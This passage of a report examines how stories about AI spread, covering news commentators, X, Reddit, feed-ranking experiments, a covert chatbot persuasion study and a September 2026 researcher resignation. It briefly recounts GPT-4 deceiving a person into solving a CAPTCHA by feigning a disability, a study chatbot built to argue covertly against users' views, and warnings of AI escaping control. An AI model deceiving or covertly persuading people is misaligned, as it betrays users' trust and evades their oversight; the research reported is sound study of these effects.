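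A small group of people provides much of the commentary on AI. Chief executives and other senior executives made up 55% of the commentators in CARMA's articles, compared with 14% for academics, whom the public trusted more. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei received three quarters of the attention given to the ten most prominent industry leaders. Audiences in many countries therefore hear about AI from the same three men, who between them tell both the abundance story and the extinction story.

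### Disputes that cut across the stories

Anthis and colleagues studied a longer period and far more text: 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, and 1,391,195 tweets from verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. They used software to group words that appear in similar contexts into topics. On Twitter, the words closest to the existential risk topic included "destroy" and "wipe out" but also "utopia", so people evidently describe the best and worst outcomes in much the same words.

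In 57 interviews with AI professionals, the researchers found three disputes that don't match the ready-made narratives. One is about whether developers should write rules for a system or let it learn from data. Critics of learning from data associate it with biased decisions today and possible extinction later, which puts the present-harms and extinction narratives on the same side. Another dispute is about whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker. Even people who expect very powerful AI disagree about this. One interviewee thought it reckless to enslave something smarter than people, while a researcher at a leading laboratory doubted that such systems would have any point of view.

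The remaining dispute is about morality, mainly whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Here the interviewees came closer to holding a single narrative, as those who engaged with moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, but not both. Most Americans in the Wisconsin survey, by contrast, said that AI was both risky and beneficial. AI professionals may be more one-sided than the public, but the difference could also come from the method. Someone who ticks both boxes on a questionnaire may still tell a one-sided story in conversation. If so, surveys make the stories people pass on seem more balanced than they are. The interview finding also depends on the judgment of the one researcher who coded all the interviews.

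### From X to people who never use it

Many AI stories start on X. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes how researchers and executives use it to announce and argue about new models, papers and resignations, often before other media cover them. They were already an influential group on Twitter before Musk bought it in 2022. Reporters who cover AI therefore have good reason to watch X closely. But AI enthusiasts are a tiny share of its users, and its mobile app had 125 million daily users in January 2026, fewer than its rival Threads, so a story that stayed among insiders would reach few people.

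Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how a story can spread from social media to the news. He announced it in a thread on X that drew more than 100 million views, though one person can account for several views. Axios credits his thread and a colleague's post with starting the news coverage that followed. By the time Gary Marcus addressed his rebuttal to the television presenter Anderson Cooper, people could hear the story without an X account.

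People who never use X can still hear the story in several ways. Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* reports on a 2025 Pew survey that asked where people look first for information about breaking news. A preferred news organization came first with 36%, followed by search engines (28%), social media (19%), and family, friends or acquaintances (5%). Social media matters more for everyday news. It was the most common regular source in a May 2026 Gallup poll, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). Much of what people see there comes from television and newspapers.

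A story can lose parts as people retell it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a warning that superintelligence is coming, so governments must regulate the industry strictly. After enough retellings, people may repeat only "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They note that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development halted, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. They didn't measure how often warnings get shortened in this way, but an experiment could. One person would read a warning and describe it to a second, who would describe it to a third, and researchers would check whether people drop the call for regulation more often than the prediction.

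### One crowd or several camps

The 2023 open letters about AI exposed a split among experts. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how thousands of researchers signed, while many who work on AI ethics were outraged and thought the signatories were preoccupied with distant dangers. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference". But people who disagree can still belong to the same network. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI, as one of many hubs in a wider culture that also includes people who want to accelerate AI development.

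*Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (Jess and Bayhan, 2024) mapped how Twitter users interacted around the letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The study collected tweets from March 15 to April 12, 2023 that combined "ChatGPT" or "OpenAI" with a term such as "LLM", and linked two accounts whenever one mentioned, replied to or retweeted the other. The words "risk", "danger" and "harm" became much more common on March 28, when the letter became major news, largely because people retweeted a few influential accounts. Use of these words fell back to about its earlier level the next day. The average mood of the tweets barely changed over the whole period.

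Jess and Bayhan also traced chains of interactions outward from Musk, who had signed the letter, and from Altman. Musk's chains led to 799 accounts and Altman's to 708. Almost everyone on Altman's chains was also on Musk's, so the network did not divide into separate audiences for the two men. If both counts refer to the 1,323 accounts in their network, about half were connected to both men and about 40% to neither.

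These connections are weak evidence that either man influenced anyone. If each account interacts with ten others, without overlap, three steps lead to 1,000 accounts. The maps also left out accounts with fewer than ten interactions, which made long chains almost certain. Most of Altman's connections formed by March 25, before the letter became major news, and Musk never tweeted about the letter directly.

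The kind of link studied also affects whether a network appears divided into camps. People often mention opponents to attack them, so a network of mentions can look united when the users are deeply divided. For this reason, *Asymmetric participation of defenders and critics of vaccines to debates* (2019) used only retweets, which usually signal agreement. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (2022) found that retweets in an argument over whether arsonists had caused the fires formed two close-knit communities with very few links between them. But retweets exaggerate such divisions. *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect* (2022) found that the accounts people retweeted posted more polarized material than the accounts they followed. People saw a more mixed selection of posts but paid more attention to users who shared their politics.

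Jess and Bayhan combined mentions, replies and retweets, so their map may hide camps that a map of retweets would show. To check, researchers would need to map the same accounts separately by mentions, by retweets and by whom they follow, and choose those accounts without assuming whether they divide into camps. For *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 539,743 tweets from 2015 to 2022 by searching for hashtags such as "AI ethics". That is a sensible way to study the history of one discussion, but it misses anyone who worried about extinction under the label "AI safety".

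### Worries built from other people's posts

Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied how people talk in online groups concerned with AI's dangers. They collected 2,428 posts from two communities on the discussion site Reddit. Members of r/AIDangers mostly discuss threats to society, while members of r/ChatbotAddiction describe their own compulsive use. A language model assigned each post to one of 14 themes. About 39% of the classified posts were about addiction, recovery, coping or mental health, and 12% were about extinction or loss of control. The theme counts add up to 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

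In the posts, people build their worries from material they found elsewhere. One user reported being "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk, and began to fear dying young. Another retold an incident in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines, by pretending to have a disability. Others told readers to "check the discussion" or listed consequences, including worthless video evidence, disputed history, dying websites and vanishing jobs. Users who post such lists combine the present-harms and extinction narratives more readily than professional advocates usually do.

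Zhu and colleagues call this risk amplification, but they didn't track what users had read before posting. People join r/AIDangers because they are already worried, and those who found the discussion unconvincing may have left without writing anything. Assigning each post only one theme also hides how often posts combined several. A stronger study would follow new members from their first post and check whether they later adopt worries that were absent from their early posts but common in the threads they replied to.

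### Family, friends and co-workers

On AI, people trust those they know more than they trust authorities. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the public relations firm Edelman, reports an online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025. In the United States, 78% trusted "someone like me" to tell the truth about generative AI, and about as many trusted friends and family. Experts, chief executives and government leaders all scored lower. Academics were the most trusted group in CARMA's poll, but it didn't offer friends or family as an answer.

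Only 5% of Americans turn first to people they know for breaking news. They may still trust their friends' judgment of it, hearing a story from the media and then asking someone they know whether to believe it. If so, a friend's opinion would matter most when the story is alarming and hard to check. A poll could test this by asking people who had heard a particular warning where they first heard it and whom they discussed it with afterwards.

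Friends and relatives who work in AI don't necessarily pass on much about it. One of the professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed told her family only that she sold data. A data scientist let his relatives think of him as a software engineer, because several of his uncles did that job. These simplified descriptions left out any story about AI's future. Other people tell stories from work that favor one narrative. A salesperson recalled a bank whose technical staff had tried to build what they called a "God bot". When he typed that his laptop was broken, it told him to phone the help desk. Anyone who hears that from a colleague has a vivid reason to think AI is overhyped, even though the technology has improved a great deal since the 2023 interview.

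### How common echo chambers are

An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mainly opinions they already hold. If most people lived in one, single narratives about AI could last because few people would hear a rival story. Axios' *Global trust data finds our shared reality is collapsing* (2026) reports that 39% of people worldwide get information at least weekly from sources whose political leaning differs from their own, based on Edelman's 2026 annual survey. This gives a rough idea of how mixed people's sources are, but the other 61% can't all be in echo chambers, because many people follow little political news of any kind.

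A political echo chamber also wouldn't necessarily limit someone to one story about AI. The Wisconsin survey found almost no difference between the parties in October 2025, so someone who heard only from fellow Republicans would still have come across both hopes and fears about AI. This could change if the parties' views keep moving apart.

Echo chambers about AI probably exist, but they are small. The two Reddit communities had about 26,500 members in total. Even if all of them were American adults, that would be about one adult in 10,000. Far more people pay little attention to AI. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the pause letter. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 56% thought developers should either never build AI that matches human experts or prove it safe first. These people were more likely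 than other respondents to seek no information about AI. If they keep the same opinion for years, that may be because they seldom come across a reason to change it.

### Influence or similarity

It is hard to tell from most of these studies why two people who know each other tell the same story about AI. One may have persuaded the other, they may have become friends because they were already alike, or they may have watched the same program.

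The same problem arises with the media people choose. Eom and colleagues say that attention to news about new technologies "increased" support for AI research and its funding. Among people who followed such news closely, 60.3% supported industry funding, compared with 52.0% of all respondents. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's support had increased. Support was also 60.7% among college graduates. If graduates follow more technology news, education could explain much of the difference. Bryson Gillette found that people who wanted AI companies to press ahead were more likely to get their information from those companies. The companies may have persuaded them, or people who already favored pressing ahead may enjoy reading what the companies publish.

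Friends can agree because they are alike, even if neither has influenced the other. In Edelman's poll, an average of 54% of people on low incomes expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 31% of those on high incomes. In a hypothetical town with equal numbers of each, suppose that 90% of friendships are between people in the same income group and nobody ever discusses AI. A worried person's friend would have a 45% chance of being worried too, compared with 41% for an unworried person's friend. Friends would seem to be passing on their worries, even though income explained the whole difference. Friends also tend to resemble each other in age, education and occupation, which could widen the gap considerably.

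The best way to separate influence from similarity is to randomise what one person hears and then measure the opinions of another. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends and send one member of each pair either an AI story or an unrelated article, chosen at random. A few weeks later they would interview the other member. Because chance decided who got the AI story, any clear difference between interviewees whose friends received it and those whose friends received the unrelated article would come from what the friends passed on.

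Such an experiment would have to be very large. In the three-country experiment by Battiston and colleagues, reading a pessimistic statement raised people's demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points. If a fifth of that effect reached their friends, demand among the friends would rise by about 1.3 points. Researchers would need more than 20,000 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, assuming that about half the friends wanted intervention anyway. A smaller study that found no effect would be weak evidence that people don't influence their friends.

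Researchers could also study contacts whom people didn't choose. Some universities assign roommates by lottery, so a student who gets a roommate worried about AI is no more likely than anyone else to have been worried beforehand. Researchers would record everyone's opinion on arrival and check whether students whose roommates arrived worried were more worried than other students by the end of the year. They wouldn't use the roommate's later opinion, because the same lecture might have alarmed both students during the year. Companies that assign new staff to teams at random could run the same test with co-workers.

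When researchers can't run a randomised experiment, they can interview the same people repeatedly about what they believe and whom they talk to. If friends were already alike before they met, the better explanation for their shared beliefs is that similar people become friends. If they grew more alike afterwards, influence becomes more plausible. But two friends could also grow more alike because they both started listening to the same podcast, so researchers would have to ask about that too. An outage or strike that removes a news source from some towns but not others can help show how much that source matters, provided beliefs in those towns were changing in similar ways beforehand.

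## What recommendation systems do to the stories people see

On social media, a *chronological feed* shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. An *algorithmic feed* starts with the posts that software predicts the person will respond to, and usually includes some from accounts they don't follow. If algorithmic feeds favor one kind of AI story, they could change what millions of people expect from AI without anyone intending it.

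### How a feed ranks posts

On January 20, 2026, X published much of the code behind its algorithmic feed, "For You" (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). X's notes to an update that May describe how the system works (X, 2026). The software first gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from elsewhere on X that resemble what the user has responded to before. It removes duplicates, old posts and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A model adapted from Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates the probability of each of 15 reactions to each remaining post, including a like, a reply, a repost and a block.

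The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. The software then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows the user those at the top. What the user does next is added to the history that the software uses for later predictions.

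The table works through an illustrative example with two posts about AI, one alarming and one measured. The weights and probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Alarming post | Measured post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 3%, adds 0.03 | 5%, adds 0.05 |
| Repost | 5 | 1%, adds 0.05 | 0.4%, adds 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 2%, adds 0.20 | 0.3%, adds 0.03 |
| Score | | 0.28 | 0.10 |

More people would like the measured post, but the alarming one scores nearly three times as high, mostly because of replies. X's list has a single probability for replies, which doesn't distinguish "everyone should read this" from "this is nonsense". Critics who argue with an alarming post may therefore help it spread.

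The scores depend heavily on the weights. If all three reactions counted equally, the two posts would score almost the same, at 0.060 and 0.057. X doesn't disclose its current weights, but Twitter published its weights in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes a data scientist's reading of them, in which a like counted half as much as a repost and a reply counted 27 times as much as a repost. With those weights, the alarming post would score about five times as high as the measured one.

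Negative reactions could reverse the order. If "not interested" has a weight of −100, and 0.2% of users would choose it for the alarming post but nobody would for the measured one, the alarming post's score falls to 0.08, below the measured post's 0.10. So a frightening story could rank lower if it irritates even a few people. Arvind Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, and he welcomes this because it lets people teach the system what they don't want.

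Narayanan was also glad that the 2023 formula seemed to ignore how long people paused over a post, since people stare at things they would never recommend. The 2026 list includes pausing, though its weight could be tiny. If the weight is larger, a post about human extinction could rank higher because people stop to look at it, even if none of them reply.

The alarming post's higher score also doesn't mean that it will reach 2.8 times as many people as the measured one. People who scroll far enough will see both posts, and only those who stop between them will miss the second. The first viewers' reactions can then change the predictions for everyone else, so the final difference in audience could be negligible or enormous. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* likewise expresses doubt that releasing part of the code will bring clarity. To find out what a feed does to people's opinions,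 researchers have to change the feed and measure the effect on opinions.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

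Before the experiment, about three quarters of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore test the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Within each starting group, they compared people who switched feeds with people who didn't. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

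| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Turning the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, and all four differences in that column are statistically significant. Turning it off had no clear effect on any of them. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, turning the algorithm on raised it by 0.12 standard deviations, so a typical person in that group would rank above about 55% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The test of turning it off was more precise because it involved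 three times as many people. Its results make it unlikely that turning the algorithm off moved views back by more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take far longer than seven weeks to change. Most people's views on AI are probably more like opinions on current issues, and the experiment on AI and the environment showed that a few paragraphs can change them a lot. But someone who has built a career or a circle of friends around one AI story may hold it more like a party loyalty, and a new feed would probably affect them less.

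The estimates for turning the algorithm on come from only about 1,200 people, and the true effect on the index could be from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. This may mean that an algorithm mostly persuades people who already lean toward what it promotes.

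### What the algorithm promoted

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic feed and their chronological feed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one, but only 3% more liberal posts. It showed 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations.

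Posts in the algorithmic feed also had about five times as many likes and comments, averaging 13,212 likes and 722 comments, compared with 2,781 likes and 145 comments in the chronological feed. The number of comments per 100 likes was therefore nearly the same, at 5.5 in the algorithmic feed and 5.2 in the chronological one. If the algorithm had strongly favored posts that start arguments, as in the invented example, its feed should have had many more comments per like. These averages depend heavily on a few huge posts, but they suggest that in 2023 X mainly promoted what was already popular.

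### Why turning it off did not undo the change

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference between the two tests. The algorithm shows someone a post by a conservative activist, and the person follows that activist. If they later go back to the chronological feed, they still see the activist's posts because that feed shows every account they follow. People who turned the algorithm off after using it for a long time would therefore keep seeing much of the same material.

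Some of the evidence supports this. The researchers looked at what people would have seen on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never turned it on, although this estimate comes from a small group. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed.

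But following new accounts probably isn't the whole explanation. The share who followed any conservative account rose by only 3.7 points, less than the shift in views on Zelensky. Some people who already followed one may have added others, and some may have changed their minds because of posts the algorithm showed them from accounts they never followed.

The two tests also involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more likely to have been to college, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish to be in control. People who want to choose their own feed may react differently when software starts choosing for them. Nobody in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again. A better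 test would be to turn it on for a group of chronological users, then turn it off for a random half of them seven weeks later. If the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on explain the pattern, both halves should keep their new opinions. In a third group, who turned the algorithm off and also unfollowed those accounts, opinions should move back toward what they were before.

### Meta's experiment in 2020

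Before this study, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had no effect on political opinion. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics ran it in cooperation with Meta, which owns both platforms, and moved some consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

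This result is consistent with the one from X. Meta's experiment only turned the algorithm off, which had no effect on political views on X either. Someone might join a platform with no opinion about AI, see posts the algorithm recommends by a researcher who expects extinction, follow him, and come to agree. If an experiment moved her to a chronological feed two years later, she would still see his posts and still agree with him. Comparing her with similar users who kept the algorithm would show no difference, even though the algorithm introduced her to the story.

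A 2018 experiment mentioned by Gauthier and colleagues also fits this explanation: people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. Leaving the platform removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so it should have an effect even where switching to a chronological feed has none.

Differences between the platforms may also explain some of the contrast. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different owners, users and algorithms, and Meta altered Facebook's feed during its experiment. Nobody has shown that *turning on* Facebook's algorithm in 2020 would have changed anyone's politics. The experiment on X shows only that finding no effect from turning an algorithm off doesn't rule this out.

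X's algorithm has also changed since the 2023 version and may not favor the same kinds of posts. The system X described in May 2026 relies on a Grok-based model and, the company says, has no hand-written rules for judging which posts are relevant.

### Automated accounts on YouTube and TikTok

Researchers can also study a recommendation system without recruiting anyone. In a *sock-puppet audit*, they create automated accounts, script their behavior and record what the platform recommends. Because the researchers control everything the accounts do, if two groups of accounts receive different recommendations, the difference must come from the platform's response to their behavior or from chance.

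Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each puppet watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, from "very left" to "very right". The researchers recorded each puppet's YouTube homepage, then had the puppet follow "up next" recommendations for 20 videos.

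The homepage mostly matched what the accounts had watched. The first recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. But some recommendations came from the other side, and the videos became barely more extreme along the trail of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (very left) to 1 (very right), the average score of very-right videos shown to very-right accounts rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

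Recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic YouTube channels never exceeded 2.5% of the total, yet 36% of the accounts received at least one. Both figures can be true because an account's chance of seeing a problematic recommendation grows with the number it follows. If 2% of recommendations are problematic and each is independent of the last, an account that follows 20 recommendations has a 33% chance of seeing at least one problematic one. Critics and defenders of YouTube can therefore quote different figures from the same data.

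The same arithmetic shows why sock puppets can mislead. These accounts always watched whatever came next. A person who stopped after five videos would have about a 10% chance of being shown a problematic one, and might then skip it. The accounts also weren't signed in, and each had a watch history limited to one political category, whereas most people also watch videos about music, repairs and football. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe how real people choose among recommendations or whether the videos change anyone's attitudes.

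Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes a study in which 527 YouTube users installed a browser extension in the fall of 2020 and followed recommendations from their own accounts for 20 steps. Each person had to click the same position in the list every time, such as the third video, so that their preferences wouldn't affect the path. The videos recommended to liberals and conservatives differed slightly but overlapped a great deal. Only 14 people, about 3%, ended up in a "rabbit hole" where the recommendations had become both extreme and narrow.

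That 3% isn't directly comparable with the 36% from the sock puppets, because a rabbit hole requires a sustained run of extreme videos, while a single one was enough to count toward the 36%. But the Brookings study is a better guide to what YouTube offers people because it used real viewing histories. It still can't show what they would choose, and someone who wants extreme videos can search for them.

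TikTok seems to treat different subjects very differently. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts, each assigned an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or American politics. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interest and point of view. When a video matched, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it.

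In one part of the audit, groups of eight accounts first watched videos on a single contested subject, then spent 15 days on TikTok's main feed. They also watched and liked any cooking videos that appeared. The table shows how many videos each group received on its subject.

| Subject | Videos received by eight accounts |
|---|---|
| American politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
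| Climate change | 6 |

TikTok accounts that showed an interest in politics soon saw mostly political videos. Those that showed an interest in climate change saw almost nothing about it and mostly saw cooking videos instead. Popularity can't fully explain this, because vaccine hashtags were about as popular as political ones. Pecher and colleagues think TikTok may suppress subjects that attract misinformation, but they can't inspect the system to check.

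Political accounts that liked only one side's videos received mostly videos from that side. Four other accounts liked both left-wing and right-wing videos and received both, but considerably more from the left. The researchers suggest that news events at the time may partly explain this tilt.

All these accounts were new and followed a script, and a platform may experiment more with a new user than with someone it has tracked for years. Cooking was also the only neutral interest. Another audit, *ClipMind* (Gong, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), found that TikTok recommended more and more similar videos to accounts interested in food or beauty, but found no rabbit holes of extreme content for accounts interested in war or mental health.

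### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A chatbot can also affect which stories people hear, and its owner could instruct it to favor one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that would work in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for a month before the experiment began. The subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They chose it partly because few people have firm views about it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and AI.

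For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever there was an opening in the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

The researchers calculated how each approach would have affected a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The one open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points. A more sensitive scale, based on three questions, detected an effect of the covert argument, but it was about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

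One reason is that the chatbot rarely delivered the covert message. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But rarity explains only part of the result. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with few openings, but their views did not shift more.

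Timing also favored the open conversation. People answered the questions immediately after it, but most had last encountered the covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people with an opening in the final 24 hours, Velez and colleagues found a larger covert effect, but it was still less than a third of the open one. The covert mentions were also shorter, with a median of 54 words compared with 212.

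Even with this cautious approach, people who received the covert version were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

A smaller test in the same study bears on whether the effects of repeated stories about AI build up over time. Before the main experiment, everyone discussed social media with the chatbot, which the researchers had told to be positive with a random group and balanced with the rest. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 84% of it survived each week. At that rate, hearing a similar message every week would eventually produce a total effect about six times that of one message. But the three-week figure is imprecise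 and could be as low as 0.02, in which case most of the effect had already faded.

The main experiment can't settle the matter, because the covert chatbot had to wait for suitable questions and most people heard its argument only a few times in eight weeks. A feed could repeat a story much more often, since a post about AI doesn't seem out of place among posts on other subjects. But a post that someone scrolls past may persuade no better than a passing remark from a chatbot.

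### What carries over to stories about AI

None of these experiments and audits tested stories about AI risk, so they don't show whether feeds favor the extinction narrative over other stories about AI risk. Applying their results to AI requires judging which results depend on the topic.

Followed accounts probably play the same role for AI. If X's algorithm shows someone a post by a safety researcher, a critic of AI companies or an executive who promises abundance, the person can follow that account and keep hearing its story whatever feed they use later. If the shift away from news organizations applied to AI as well as politics, people using X's algorithm in 2023 would have heard less about AI from journalists and more from campaigners and popular personalities.

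X's algorithm moved people to the right because of what it promoted to American users in 2023, and we can't infer from that which AI story it would promote now. The TikTok results give even more reason for caution. Accounts that behaved in the same way received about 850 times as many videos about politics as about climate change. TikTok might fill an interested user's feed with videos about AI extinction, as it did with politics, or show cooking videos instead, as it did with climate change.

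Engagement ranking also doesn't necessarily leave people with a single story. Someone who argues with every post that predicts extinction will probably see more of them, because the software predicts more replies. Someone who likes posts about both lost jobs and rogue machines will probably see both, as the TikTok accounts with mixed interests saw both political sides. People who respond to only one story are the most likely to end up with a narrow feed, but they may have already preferred that story.

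Brookings reports that recommendations drive around 70% of views on YouTube, so the algorithm probably has a large effect on who sees a popular explanatory video about AI risk. If a video about superintelligence gets ten million views, that number doesn't show how many people watched to the end, how many were already worried, or how many changed their minds.

Researchers could audit a platform by setting up sock puppet accounts that each favor one story about AI (extinction, present harms, abundance or hype) and counting how often the platform then recommends each story. Adding accounts that like two rival stories would show whether the platform keeps recommending both. Researchers would also need to repeat the audit with real people's accounts, which the Brookings study used.

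Researchers could measure the effect on beliefs by changing the order of posts. Gauthier and colleagues describe a study in which a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, and this affected how they felt about the other party. A similar extension could move up posts about extinction for one random group and posts about present harms for another, and leave a third group's feeds unchanged. After two months, the researchers would ask everyone about each danger separately and record which accounts they had started to follow. They would then remove the extension and ask again later. With about 1,100 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the X study.

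## The September 2026 alarm as a test case

In September 2026, one resignation took the extinction narrative from X to television and national politics within days. The news spread too widely to leave a control group, but pollsters had been asking Americans about AI for years, so their earlier results show roughly what people believed before the alarm.

### The first three days

Jacob Coxon announced on X on Tuesday, September 8, that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he predicted AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise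 on safety to beat its rivals, but feared that the pressure to race would make it do so.

Huamani writes that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, although that was presumably the number of views. By the afternoon of September 10 the count had passed 150 million, according to Forlini (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon in a public post. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* credits his post with making the warning far more explosive. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that without better alignment methods, he expected people to permanently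 lose control of superintelligence, and that most people could then die.

CBS, the BBC and the Guardian reported Hubinger's estimate, according to the commentary blog SmarterArticles (*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for senators, but he had already been working on legislation to pause AI development.

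Many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public. Coxon had written that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. But he kept his OpenAI shares, so he still had a financial stake in the industry. Forlini complained instead that Coxon never told the public what to do. Coxon's thread had causes, actors and an ending, but it lacked the practical advice that usually completes a narrative. This omission may have helped it spread, because a senator who wanted a pause and a minister who wanted a treaty could both use it.

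### Warnings that traveled less

People with better credentials had given similar warnings before. The table compares them with Coxon's, using Lichtenberg's figures for all the earlier posts.

| Warning | Message | Were data centers a major dispute? | Had the summer's escapes begun? | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, May 2023 | 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe | No | No | No comparable figure |
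| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety lost out to "shiny products" | Hardly | No | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | Opinion was just turning | No | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Letter from over 1,100 AI employees, July 2026 | Government should support tools for pacing AI | Yes | Yes | No comparable figure |
| Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes | Yes | Over 150 million in about two days |

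Sharma's and Coxon's counts both cover roughly the first two days, so they are fairly comparable. Coxon's is about 150 times as high, and his thread had about 25 times as many views as Leike's. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical", but the line he quotes is a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma's phrase could refer to almost any danger. Coxon told a much clearer story because he said what might happen, to whom and how soon.

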